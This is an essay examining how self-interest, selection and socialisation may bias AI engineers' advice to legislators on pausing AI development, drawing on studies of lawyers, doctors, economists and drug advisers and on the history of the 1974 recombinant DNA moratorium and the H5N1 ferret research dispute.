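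Regulators often treat a conflict of interest as a temptation to lie. They can punish an auditor who knowingly approves false accounts, but the threat of punishment has little effect on one who has convinced himself that the accounts are accurate. An engineer could likewise be sincere and still give biased advice.

Lawyers behave similarly. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) describes a moot-court competition in which first-year law students argued for randomly assigned sides. The legal problems were closely balanced, yet on average the students came to believe that the law favoured their side. In another experiment, Engel and Glöckner offered students €100 for accurately predicting a court's ruling in a simulated criminal case. The students still leaned towards the side they were playing, whether prosecution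 or defence.

Experience doesn't seem to remove this bias. In a study of about 2,000 California civil trials that Stark and Milyavsky cite, litigants and their lawyers often rejected settlement offers that were better than what they later got in court. More experienced lawyers made these errors as often as less experienced ones. Some of the errors were surely bad luck, since a reasonable forecast can turn out wrong, but experienced lawyers should have made fewer if they had learned to correct for bias.

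Learning about motivated reasoning may not protect an engineer from it. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that telling disputants about self-serving bias changed neither their predictions nor how often they settled. The disputants expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

Asking people to list the weaknesses in their own side's case worked much better. Babcock and colleagues gave the motorcycle case to 98 business students and had half of them make such a list before guessing the award. The two sides' guesses differed by $4,676 in this group, compared with $21,783 in the group without the list. Only 4% of the pairs who had made lists failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others.

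But when other researchers tried the technique on practising lawyers with real cases, it did not work. The researchers suggested that people resist it more when they are deeply invested in the outcome. If so, it may not help engineers whose careers depend on the answer very much.

Stark and Milyavsky then tested 468 students at twelve American law schools. Students who strongly preferred clear answers to ambiguity were more biased than the rest. Listing weaknesses reduced the bias in their predictions of the judge's award, but their ideas of a fair settlement stayed biased. Advice about a pause also involves both a prediction and a judgment about fairness, so an engineer who has conscientiously corrected her forecast of the danger may still have a self-serving idea of how much danger it is fair to impose on everyone else.

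All of these experiments assigned people a side for a short time. Years in a well-paid job could plausibly affect judgment more, though an engineer also regularly finds out when her technical predictions are wrong. She gets little such feedback on her predictions about pauses, because nobody has yet tried one across the industry.

### Selection

People's views can also line up with their interests when none of them is biased. Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, contrasts the experiments with an older theory by Priest and Klein. In their model, each side in a lawsuit honestly estimates what the case is worth, with random errors that favor neither side. Most pairs settle, and a pair goes to trial when the plaintiff's estimate happens to be much higher than the defendant's. Someone who studied only the trials would find that plaintiffs made higher estimates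 than defendants, and might wrongly conclude that their roles had biased them.

Someone who studied only the staff of AI companies could make the same mistake. Suppose 1,000 engineers estimate the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe before any of them works in the industry. Half say 5% and half say 15%. If 40% of the less worried engineers and 10% of the more worried ones then join frontier companies, the companies employ 200 less worried engineers and 50 more worried ones, and their average estimate is 7%. The average among the 750 who did not join is 11%. A survey would show that insiders worry less than outsiders, even though nobody had changed their mind.

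Some people in AI safety are adding to this selection on purpose. They advise engineers never to work at a frontier company, because its main product is research that brings dangerous systems closer. They think most of the safety work at these companies helps enable or excuse further scaling, and that a new recruit has almost no chance of slowing the company down. They recommend policy organisations and independent research groups instead. The advice may be good for safety, but the engineers who follow it are probably those most sympathetic to a pause. If the engineers who remain oppose a pause, their opposition is therefore weaker evidence against it.

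Other people join because they are worried, as Nanda said of many of his colleagues, and this pushes the average the other way. Ben and Lawrence, in *Debate*, considered when that could be a good reason. They had received their sides at random and spent less than two hours looking for the strongest arguments, so neither was necessarily giving his own opinion. (If they were anything like the moot-court students, they may have ended up believing it a little.)

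Ben, who had to defend taking such jobs, suggested that a worried person might have a concrete plan for preventing a disaster, might rise through the company and resign in protest when it did something especially bad, or might use a senior position to warn the public. He thought it could even make sense, in very dark circumstances, to stay just so that someone opposed to the project had some power. Lawrence replied that perhaps fewer than ten of the thousands who had joined citing safety fitted any of these descriptions. His number was a guess, but his suspicion has a sound basis, because a job that offers a lot of money and status will attract people who would like an ethical reason for taking it.

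Lawrence also claimed that companies tend to hire agreeable people, who are more open to peer pressure. If that is true, hiring strengthens the effect of socialisation. Companies can also choose which employees to send to a hearing, so a legislature may hear from people who are less worried than the average engineer at the same company.

### Socialisation and inside information

In his assigned role, Lawrence said that ideas such as a pause become "unthinkable" inside AI companies. This can happen without anyone forbidding them. If everyone at lunch treats a pause as a fantasy, a newcomer who takes it seriously has to defend it alone and seldom hears anyone else make a good case for it. After a year or two, she may have learned a dozen objections to a pause but no new arguments for it.

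An engineer's colleagues can tell her the truth and still give her an uneven picture. She hears every week about rivals' progress and about problems the safety team has fixed. She probably hears much less about how governments could verify an agreement to stop.

An engineer also learns from colleagues what to count as safety work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's ratings of the models' answers, began partly as research on making AI do what people want. It also made chatbots much easier to sell. An engineer whose team calls such work safety research may sincerely tell a committee that her company invests heavily in safety, while a critic would count much of the same spending as product development.

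Ben thought a determined person could resist this kind of pressure. She could publish in advance what would make her leave, and promise to quit if two of the three outsiders she met with every quarter told her to. Lawrence doubted many people would agree to this, or that the companies would hire those who did, but they both thought someone should try it.

An engineer working at a company may change her mind for good reasons. She may learn that the company's tests are better or worse than outsiders suppose. If good evidence changed her view, it should also change the views of outsiders who see it. But confidentiality often prevents them from seeing it, and then they can't tell whether she learned something or just adopted her colleagues' views.

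### What scientists have said about themselves

A few famous scientists have described feeling these influences themselves. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, said at a 1954 hearing on his security clearance that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after it has worked. He was discussing the hydrogen bomb. In 1949, he and other government advisers had opposed a crash programme to build one, but by 1951 physicists had found a far better design, and he said that nobody could argue with it.

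Oppenheimer's account is evidence that the appeal of the work itself can change a person's view, because the better design did not answer a moral objection to the weapon. But the government was questioning his loyalty, partly because he had opposed the weapon earlier, so he had a reason to describe his change of mind as a technical matter.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to make modern AI possible, gave a similar answer in 2015. The *New Yorker* reported that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about the dangers of AI, asked him why he did the research if he expected governments to misuse it. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". When he left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, he told the *New York Times* that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the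 work if he hadn't. That may well be true, since many groups were working on neural networks by then, but by calling it an excuse Hinton suggested that it was not his real reason for doing the work.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, has said he knew the arguments about catastrophic risk for years before he took them seriously. He had thought human-level AI was a long way off, and he had wanted to feel good about his work. ChatGPT changed his forecast, and thinking about his children's and grandchild's future made the danger harder to ignore. Bengio spent most of his career at a university, so his account suggests that someone can ignore a risk even without company equity to protect.

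These accounts are better evidence that such influences exist than of how common they are. The selective memory that Kunda described also affects how people explain their past selves. A scientist who now campaigns for caution may remember his earlier optimism as wishful thinking, even if it was a reasonable reading of the evidence at the time. Bengio's belief that human-level AI was decades away was common among experts, including some who had no research of their own to feel good about.

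### How to tell the explanations apart

Researchers could learn more by asking engineers, before they apply for jobs, what they think of an AI pause, and then asking the same people again for several years, including those who turned down offers. Each explanation predicts a different pattern in the views of those who join.

| | Motivated reasoning | Selection | Socialisation | Learning from evidence |
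|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before applying** | Same as other engineers | Already less favourable to a pause | Same as other engineers | Same as other engineers |
| **First years in the job** | Views shift as the stake grows | Little change | Views move towards the team's | Views shift, and so do those of outsiders who see the evidence |
| **After selling most of her shares** | Views shift part of the way back | No change | No change | No change |
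| **After leaving the industry** | Views drift back | No change | Views move towards those of new colleagues | No change |

Real careers make it hard to tell whether an interest changed someone's view. Someone may adopt a convenient view as soon as she starts hoping for a job offer, and people who sell their shares or resign often do so because their views have already changed. The best available substitute for random assignment might be to compare applicants who narrowly got a job with those who narrowly missed one, since the two groups should have started with similar opinions. A single survey of people in industry and universities, however large, can't show whether their jobs changed their views or they chose jobs that suited views they already held.

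### Motives do not refute arguments

Anyone can explain away an opinion by pointing to a motive. An engineer who opposes a pause can be accused of wanting to keep her job, and one who supports it of wanting to impress her worried friends or hold back a rival company. Even if the accusation is true, it doesn't show that she is wrong. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from. Both sides in the motorcycle case leaned towards their own interests, but knowing that would not have told anyone what the judge had awarded.

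People also tend to apply these explanations to their opponents, as Babcock's disputants did. Kahan jokes in Discover that research on motivated reasoning is humbling, unless motivated reasoning makes us see it only in people who disagree with us.

An engineer's motives matter most when her listeners have to take her word for something. Suppose she tells a committee that a bill's limit on computing power would miss certain dangerous models. The committee's staff can check that, and once they have, her reasons for raising it don't matter. But if she says she believes her company can handle the risk, she is offering her opinion as evidence. Her opinion is good evidence only if she would have said something else had the risk been greater, and a large stake makes it less likely that she would have.

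Listeners who suspect an engineer of bias should also ask her for the best case against her own position because, if Kunda is right, sincere but biased advice is likely to leave things out more often than it states falsehoods. Asking fifty engineers from her company won't help much, because they share her stake, passed through the same hiring process and have heard much the same things at work. Even if listeners give her opinion no weight, they are left with what they believed before she spoke and have no new reason to believe the opposite.

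## How much do interests shift expert advice in other fields?

The people who argued the motorcycle case had a few dollars at stake and had held their side for about an hour, whereas a surgeon has spent years learning to operate and an economist may work for the same central bank for most of her life. Researchers can't assign careers at random, so they compare experts whose careers give them different interests. Some of the most useful comparisons involve doctors' attachment to their own specialty, which resembles an engineer's attachment to frontier work.

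### Doctors and their own treatments

Urologists treat early prostate cancer by surgically removing the prostate, and radiation oncologists treat it with radiation. *Comparison of Recommendations by Urologists and Radiation Oncologists* (Fowler et al., 2000) gave the same survey to random samples of both groups in the United States, and 504 urologists and 559 radiation oncologists responded. For a man with an intermediate-grade tumour that had not spread and a life expectancy of more than ten years, 93% of the urologists preferred surgery, while 72% of the radiation oncologists thought surgery and radiation were equally good.

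At the time, no good trial had settled the question. The British ProtecT trial randomly assigned 1,643 men to surgery, radiotherapy or monitoring. Its 2023 results showed that about 3% of them had died of prostate cancer after 15 years, with no significant difference between the groups. So the radiation oncologists were closer to the truth about survival, but their answer also served their interests, since radiotherapy could keep attracting patients if they believed it worked as well as surgery.

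Income may explain some of this disagreement, but experience alone could also produce it. Most men with early prostate cancer do well whatever treatment they have, so urologists and radiation oncologists who follow their patients for years both see mostly good results from their own treatment. *Radiotherapy after Radical Prostatectomy* (Lavallée, Fergusson and colleagues, 2013) found that the two specialties also disagree about when to give radiation after surgery. The study used standardised written cases, so the two groups can't have disagreed merely because they were thinking of different patients.

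Ontario's cancer agency has recommended that every patient with early prostate cancer see both kinds of specialist before treatment, according to *The effect of selection and referral biases*. This lets the patient hear from both doctors, though it doesn't remove either one's bias.

Advice on breast-cancer screening also varies with the specialty of the doctors who write it. *Author's specialty and conflicts of interest contribute to conflicting guidelines for screening mammography* (Norris et al., 2012) compared 12 guidelines on whether women aged 40 to 49 should have routine mammograms, the breast X-rays that radiologists read. Eight guidelines recommended routine screening, and five of those had a radiologist among their authors. The other four had none. Primary care doctors made up 38% of authors on the guidelines that recommended routine screening and 90% on the rest. A guideline was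 also more likely to recommend routine screening if its lead author had recently published a lot on diagnosing and treating breast disease.

On the best estimate, panels with a radiologist had about six times the odds of recommending screening, but twelve guidelines are too few to measure the effect well, and the data were also compatible with no effect. The radiologists may not have caused any difference, because a society of radiologists will naturally fill its panel with radiologists and might have endorsed screening whoever sat on it.

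Doctors who don't read mammograms can also be enthusiastic about them. In *Screening mammography beliefs and recommendations*, a survey of American primary care doctors, 84% of family physicians and 81% of internists said they recommended mammograms to women in their forties, though the guidelines they endorsed most, from the US Preventive Services Task Force, did not call for routine screening at that age. Obstetrician-gynaecologists believed in mammograms even more strongly, perhaps because their own professional college recommended them.

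*Conclusions in systematic reviews of mammography for breast cancer screening* recounts that the Task Force raised its starting age for routine mammograms from 40 to 50 in 2009. The Task Force lowered it back to 40 in 2024. Even if the radiologists' interests biased them, their advice matched what later became the official recommendation, and anyone who had dismissed it because of those interests would have had to change their position.

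### Researchers who believe in a therapy

Psychotherapy researchers often test treatments that they invented, teach or practise. Their field calls a researcher's preference for such a treatment "allegiance". Little of it has to do with company money, so it is one of the better tests of the effect of attachment to one's own work.

*Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research* (Munder et al., 2013) combined 30 meta-analyses, which are statistical summaries of many studies. It found an average correlation of 0.26 between researchers' allegiance to a therapy and how well that therapy performed. If half of all results counted as good for the therapy being tested, a correlation of this size would mean that about 63% of results from its supporters were good, compared with 37% from everyone else.

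Researchers may come to prefer a therapy because it works, in which case their allegiance would go with good results without causing them. But researchers can also give a therapy they favour an unfair advantage without meaning to. Psychotherapy trials can't be double-blind, because therapists have to know which treatment they are giving. *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* describes how a researcher's preference could affect the result. For example, the therapists who deliver the rival treatment may be poorly trained in it, and disappointing results may never be published.

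This seems to have happened to supportive therapy, in which the therapist listens and encourages without directing the patient. It looked weaker than other treatments in studies of depression, but did about as well after one group of reviewers adjusted for researchers' allegiance. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy* (2025) reports this result and a similar problem in its own, wider set of studies. Many of those studies came from researchers who favoured a competing approach, and many tested a version of the therapy that no practitioner would have considered a proper treatment.

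The same review treats allegiance as an ordinary human tendency to believe in one's own ideas. It cites research suggesting that allegiance may do less damage when researchers accept that it could affect them. This is more hopeful than Babcock's experiments, in which warning people about bias had no effect. Another option is to let supporters of each therapy plan and supervise their own side of the trial, so that neither therapy is delivered half-heartedly.

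### Economists who work for central banks

In quantitative easing (QE), a central bank creates money to buy bonds, mainly to lower long-term interest rates. Central banks did this on a huge scale after the 2008 financial crisis, and their own economists then studied whether it had worked. *Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) compared those economists' findings with academics' findings, using 54 papers on the United States, Britain and the euro area.

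Papers by central-bank economists reported larger effects on output and inflation than academic papers did, and described those effects more positively in their abstracts. All the central-bank papers that estimated the effect on output found it statistically significant, but only about half of the academic papers did.

The study also found that central-bank economists who had reported larger effects on output went on to have more successful careers. In a survey, central banks said that managers were substantially involved in producing research. BFI's *Fifty Shades of QE* (2020), a summary from the University of Chicago, mentions career advancement and the bank's reputation as possible influences on the findings. An economist could respond to such incentives without falsifying anything. Estimates of QE's effects depend on choices about data and models, and she might check her work for longer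 when the effect came out small.

These economists' situation is probably the closest to that of an engineer at an AI company. They are salaried experts judging a policy on which their employer has staked its reputation, and they can't gain much from any single answer except through their careers. Two of the four researchers who made the comparison worked for central banks themselves, so the finding was not obviously convenient for them.

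Martin Weale and Tomasz Wieladek, who had both worked at the Bank of England and published their own estimates of QE's effects, argued in 2022 that some of these differences lose statistical significance under methods that give less weight to extreme estimates. Fabo and colleagues replied in 2023 that there was no good reason to give those estimates less weight, because most of them came from influential central-bank papers that had helped central banks explain the policy to the public. That is a fair answer if the concern is what the public heard, but if a few papers account for much of the gap, the typical central-bank economist is less biased than the averages suggest.

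The academics are not a neutral standard either. A professor can build a reputation by showing that a famous policy failed, and central-bank staff may know more about how their bank carried it out. The two groups disagree in the direction their careers would predict, but the comparison doesn't show which is closer to the truth. The promotions are more troubling because the economists being compared all worked for central banks. Still, the ones who found large effects may have been better economists in other ways.

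### Money from drug companies

Researchers have studied financial interests more often than career interests, and usually with larger samples. In 2007, the diabetes drug rosiglitazone came under suspicion of causing heart attacks. In *Association between industry affiliation and position on cardiovascular risk with rosiglitazone*, Wang and colleagues (2010) collected 202 articles that commented on this risk and looked up their authors' financial ties. Authors who viewed the drug's safety favourably were 4.3 times as likely to have ties to its manufacturers as those who viewed it unfavourably. The link was at least as strong in opinion articles, where authors have the most freedom to interpret the evidence.

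The ratio compares how common payments were among defenders and critics of a drug, and companies prefer to hire doctors who already like their products, so it doesn't show that a payment makes a doctor four times as likely to defend a drug. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, which reviews this research, reports a similar result for sugary drinks. Review authors with financial ties to the industry were five times as likely as others to find no link between the drinks and weight gain, though again the ties may not have caused the difference.

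*Factors Associated with Results and Conclusions of Trials of Thiazolidinediones* avoids part of this problem. It covers trials of rosiglitazone and a closely related drug, pioglitazone. Results were more favourable to a drug when the corresponding author had financial ties to the trial's sponsor, and less favourable when a competitor had paid for the trial. A drug's quality can't explain why it did worse in its competitors' trials, so the sponsor must have affected something, such as the choice of dose or comparison treatment, or which results were published.

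Votes are closer to the advice a legislature asks for. Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 outside experts who advised the US Food and Drug Administration on drugs between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only financial ties were to the company that made the drug had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour, compared with members who had no ties. If a member with no ties had a 50% chance of voting in favour, a member with those ties would have a 60% chance. Members who served on an advisory board for that company alone had 4.97 times the odds, which would mean an 83% chance.

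Members with ties to both the company and its competitors voted much like members with no ties. Someone who advises six drug companies has little reason to favour one of them. It is also possible that every company wants to hire the most eminent experts, while an expert hired by only one company is more likely to already admire its drug.

This is stronger evidence than a comparison of published articles, because members of a committee saw the same presentations and answered the same question. It still isn't an experiment, and it covers only the interests that members reported. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) note in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that the agency has paid less attention to committee members who represent patients or consumers, even though drug companies fund some of the organisations they are active in.

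### Is a job a stronger influence than a grant?

Diels, Cunha and colleagues tried to compare professional and financial conflicts of interest directly in *Association of financial or professional conflict of interest to research outcomes* (2011). They collected 94 articles on the health risks or nutritional value of genetically modified food. They recorded a professional conflict when an author worked for a company that would benefit from a favourable result, and a financial conflict when such a company had funded the study. Two people independently classified each article's conclusions, and a third, who had not seen their classifications, recorded funding and employers.

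All 41 articles with a company-affiliated author were favourable to the product. Of the 51 other articles that reached a clear conclusion, 39 (76%) were favourable. Funding alone made no detectable difference. Five of the six articles with a financial conflict were favourable, as were 29 of the 37 without one.

The data don't show that careers matter more than money. Six articles are far too few to rule out a large effect of funding, and 49 of the 94 articles did not declare who had paid for them. Many of those 49 had a company author, so the company had probably paid. The professional conflicts also involved money, because company scientists draw salaries. And companies may assign their own staff mainly to studies they already expect to turn out well, so the perfect record may partly reflect which studies they chose to do.

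The other studies can be compared only roughly, by converting their correlations and odds into standard deviations, the usual unit for the spread of a set of results. Allegiance to a therapy is associated with a difference of a little over half a standard deviation, an exclusive tie to a drug company with about a fifth, and a seat on its advisory board with nearly nine-tenths. These numbers can't reliably rank the interests, because some come from trial results and others from committee votes. But they make it hard to argue that only money matters, since allegiance is associated with a sizeable difference in a field where few of the researchers worked for a company.

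### Does self-interest predict political opinions?

An engineer who advises on an AI pause gives an opinion about public policy as well as a technical judgment, and political scientists have often found that self-interest has surprisingly little effect on such opinions. *The Role of Self-Interest in Social and Political Attitudes* (1991), by David Sears and Carolyn Funk, reviewed the evidence. White parents whose children might be bused to racially mixed schools were hardly more opposed to busing than other white adults. Party loyalties and general values predicted people's opinions much better than self-interest did.

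Sears and Funk allowed for exceptions, mainly where the personal stake was large and obvious. For example, California homeowners were especially keen on a 1978 measure that cut their property taxes. Donald Green and Ann Elizabeth Gerken found another exception in 1989: smokers were much more hostile than non-smokers to cigarette taxes and to limits on where people could smoke, although the two groups otherwise had similar politics. The limits mostly threatened something they enjoyed rather than their money, so the smokers' position was fairly close to that of an engineer who would miss her work.

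In *Self‐Interest Is Often a Major Determinant of Issue Attitudes*, Weeden and Kurzban (2017) dispute the general conclusion that self-interest has little effect on political attitudes. They argue that earlier researchers defined interests too narrowly and hid their effects with statistical controls. For example, poor people might support welfare spending because it helps them, and therefore also come to describe themselves as believers in equality. A study that controls for belief in equality would then find that income explains little of the remaining difference in support for welfare, even though income led to that belief. In ProSocial World's *We like to think people vote against their self interest*, a popular summary of their case, they cite a 2008 book that called it a scholarly consensus that self-interest "is not a major determinant of issue attitudes or voting choices".

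The economist Bryan Caplan thinks Weeden and Kurzban overcorrect by attributing too much of people's opinions to self-interest. In *Conspiracy Theory*, published on Bet On It, he imagines volunteers who work at a soup kitchen every week and receive one free lunch at McDonald's a year. The lunch is a benefit, but far too small to explain the work. Caplan complains that Weeden and Kurzban rarely ask how large an interest is before they use it to explain an opinion. He adds that they treat education as a sign of what people stand to gain, when educated people might understand a policy's effects better.

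Caplan's objection works well against self-interest explanations of opinions on remote issues, and Kurzban partly agrees. He told Penn Arts & Sciences Magazine's *Democracy May Be Less Deliberative Than You Think* that self-interest may not count in areas far from everyday concerns. The two camps therefore agree more than their titles suggest, at least about large and direct stakes. An AI engineer's opinion of a law on disclosing test results could easily have little to do with her interests, but a ban on her current job would be a large and obvious loss, and even Sears and Funk expected self-interest to affect opinions in such cases.

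### Technology founders

Technology founders are a useful test because their opinions match their interests on some issues and contradict them on others. *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2018) surveyed founders and chief executives in February 2017. It received 691 responses, from 16% of those invited, and analysed only US citizens or residents, most of whom were millionaires.

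When asked to choose among four combinations of regulation and redistribution, 60.1% of the founders said that the government should not tightly regulate business but should tax the wealthy to fund social programmes. Only 34.7% of Democratic Party donors chose that combination. Most founders (83%) supported higher taxes on people earning more than $1 million a year, which would cost many of them money. Yet 82% wanted the government to make it easier to fire workers, which would suit them as employers.

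Self-interest alone would predict the founders' second opinion, their opposition to regulation, but not their first. To test whether they opposed regulation because it would hurt their own industry, Broockman and colleagues asked half of them whether Uber could fairly raise its fares when demand was high, and the other half whether florists could fairly raise their prices on a holiday. Of the founders asked about Uber, 93% said yes. Of those asked about florists, 96% said yes, even though they had nothing to gain from expensive flowers. Among Democrats in the general public, 61% called the florists' price increase unfair.

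The researchers then looked at students at Stanford, which produces more founders than any other American university. Among computer science students, 57% chose low regulation with redistribution, compared with 39% of biology students. So selection seems to explain a good part of the founders' outlook, because people who distrust regulation were already more likely to be studying computer science. Experience or interest probably explains some of it too, because the students resembled other Democrats on labour unions, while 74% of the founders wanted unions to have less influence.

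This should make people slower to assume that an engineer opposes an AI law because of her shares, since she may have distrusted regulation before she owned any. It is weaker evidence about engineers' views on a pause. Most of the founders' companies would have survived stricter rules for taxis or florists, and founders who told a survey they favoured higher taxes didn't pay more tax as a result. The founders were also employers, whereas many engineers at AI companies have never run a business.

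### How much of this applies to AI engineers?

The career studies all compare people who chose their own careers, so none of them can prove that a career changed anyone's advice. Their agreement is still some evidence, because surgeons, therapists and central bankers have different incomes and very different training. In each case, the experts tended to rate their own side's work more highly than outsiders did, and AI engineers would be unusual if they didn't do the same.

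But part of the tendency may come from knowledge. A urologist recommends surgery partly because she knows how to do it well, and it may be the better choice when she does it. An engineer's familiarity with technical fixes could make her too confident in them, even if she had no shares and disliked her job. The advice a legislator gets leans the same way in either case, but the remedy is different. An engineer who lacks information about pauses could learn from an expert on verifying arms agreements, while one who doesn't want to lose her work might listen to the same expert and find reasons to disagree.

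The reassuring result about drug committees does not apply to an industry-wide AI pause. Ties to several companies seemed harmless there because a gain for one was often a loss for its competitors. Someone who consults for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may well be even-handed about which company has the safest model. But she would lose all three clients in a pause, so all three ties would give her a reason to oppose it.

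Patients with prostate cancer can also consult a rival specialist who knows the disease just as well and has the opposite interest. It is harder for legislators to find two equally informed AI experts with opposing interests, because few people with recent experience training frontier models have built a career on stopping that work.

An engineer could also lose far more from a ban than the experts in these studies stood to lose. If new evidence favoured radiotherapy, a urologist would lose some patients but keep her profession, and a central-bank economist whose paper found a small effect would still have a job. The medical and economic studies may therefore understate how strongly an engineer's interests sway her judgment. But an engineer who takes the risk of catastrophe seriously also has to worry that bad advice would kill her, which those experts did not. Studies in other fields can't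 show how she would weigh that risk against her job.

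## What happened when scientists advised on halting their own research?

Biologists have twice had to advise on whether to halt research in their own field. In the 1970s they debated whether to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and since 2011 they have argued about whether to continue laboratory work that makes viruses more dangerous. Both times, many of the advisers stood to lose experiments of their own. The disagreement between urologists and radiation oncologists over surgery is different, because nobody has asked either group whether to abolish it.

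### The halt of 1974

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s they learned to insert a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium copies along with its own. They mostly used *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to modify *E. coli* with DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, but he postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped.

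In April 1974 Berg gathered seven scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to discuss the hazards, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Berg, David Baltimore, Herbert Boyer and eight others then signed an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), in which they asked scientists worldwide to defer two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself. The signatories admitted that their concern was about "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that the halt would delay, and perhaps end, some worthwhile experiments.

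Berg's planned experiment with the monkey virus was now off limits to everyone, including him. Some of the other signatories gave up less. The letter mentions unpublished work in which Boyer, David Hogness and Ronald Davis had joined fruit-fly DNA to the DNA of plasmids and bacterial viruses. For experiments with animal DNA, the signatories asked scientists only to weigh them carefully before going ahead. Tumour viruses and antibiotic resistance looked more dangerous than fruit flies, so there was a good scientific reason to treat them differently. The distinction also left three of the signatories free to continue work they had already started.

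Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine, all of them observed the halt, the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. Time's *Doomsday* identified only one earlier attempt at such self-policing, in 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany.

Some biologists had already objected to safety precautions, a smaller sacrifice than halting research. At a 1973 meeting on laboratory hazards, Francis Black of Yale warned that precautions would reduce the number of grants and slow cancer research. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes him as telling colleagues who believed in cancer research to "accept some risk", even if five or ten people died. He was worried about both grants and cancer patients, and he may not have known how much each worry contributed to his view.

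### Who met at Asilomar, and what they left out

The letter had also called for an international meeting, which took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, counts some 150 people, mostly American scientists, along with representatives of companies and government agencies and 16 journalists. A few lawyers also attended. Laboratory technicians, who would probably have been the first to catch anything that escaped, had no delegation, and neither did the people who lived near the laboratories.

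The Asilomar organisers confined the agenda to safety and left out ethics. The encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference* explains that this technical framing strengthened the case for letting scientists govern themselves, because only scientists could solve a technical problem. Some participants wanted no rules, while others wanted public involvement and an explicit ban on biological weapons. GMWatch (2025), which campaigns against genetically modified food, quotes the historian Charles Weiner's complaint that the meeting dealt with "the means, not the ends". Participants discussed how to do the research safely but said little about whether to do it or who should decide.

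The organisers also ruled out discussion of biological warfare, saying that the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already covered it. They knew that the subject worried many participants but feared an alarmist overreaction, according to the South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists came together to set biosafety standards at Asilomar* (2025). The Soviet Union, which had signed the convention and sent three scientists to Asilomar, was planning secret weapons work with the same techniques.

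The participants at Asilomar agreed to match precautions to risk, which let most of them return to work. The more dangerous an experiment looked, the more secure the laboratory had to be, and many experiments also required weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside it. The participants still deferred the most dangerous experiments, but *Trust in Science*, which compares these events with the later debate about gene editing, points out that the conference partly lifted the letter's ban.

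The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the country's biology research, turned the recommendations into guidelines in 1976 (Embryo Project Encyclopedia). The agency began to relax them within three years and had freed most experiments from strict controls by the early 1980s. In August 2026, NIH (2026) proposed to replace the guidelines with a policy that covers all biological hazards and removes "red tape for low-risk research".

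### Sacrifice or self-protection?

Admirers of Asilomar say the scientists put public safety ahead of their own research. Critics think they acted early to keep control and avoid legislation.

Good evidence supports the critics' view of the conference itself. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers who attended, told Michigan Public (2025) that the legal experts had warned the researchers that "there would be others who would step in" if they did not take the lead. In 1977, members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate the research, but many biologists lobbied against them and none passed. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA and signed the 1974 letter, later regretted supporting the halt. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* reports that from 1975 he campaigned against any law on recombinant DNA.

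Some of the signatories also had money at stake. Stanford applied for a patent on the gene-splicing method of Boyer and another signatory, Stanley Cohen, in November 1974, while the halt was in force. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. The new industry benefited from stable rules and a reputation for responsible conduct. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, finds that local regulation around Boston helped commercial biotechnology to operate there.

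Self-protection is a poor explanation of the letter, because no legislature was considering a law on recombinant DNA in July 1974 and few people outside the field had heard of the technique. Scientists who only wanted to be left alone would have done better to say nothing. The letter deserves more trust because its advice went against the signers' own interests.

By the time of the conference, the public knew about the danger, so the same scientists could protect themselves by writing the rules. They had been willing to pause some experiments, but were much less willing to let anyone else decide which ones.

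The scientists also gave up little. The pause covered two kinds of experiment for about seven months before the conference began to lift it, and molecular biologists had plenty of other experiments to do in the meantime.

### Bird flu in ferrets

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The dispute is about the small part in which scientists make a dangerous pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. In 2011, Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin each altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread between people. Fouchier and Kawaoka wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread more easily, and which mutations health officials should watch for.

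The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity whether journals should publish the results. The board's voting members were mostly life scientists, with a few specialists in law, security and public health. NIH managed the board and had helped pay for the experiments. In December 2011 the board advised the journals to leave out the methods. Influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, then agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, and the pause lasted about a year.

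In March 2012, after seeing revised papers and new data, the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's work and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, complained to NIH that some of the outside experts who had explained the evidence to the members did the same kind of research and so had a conflict of interest.

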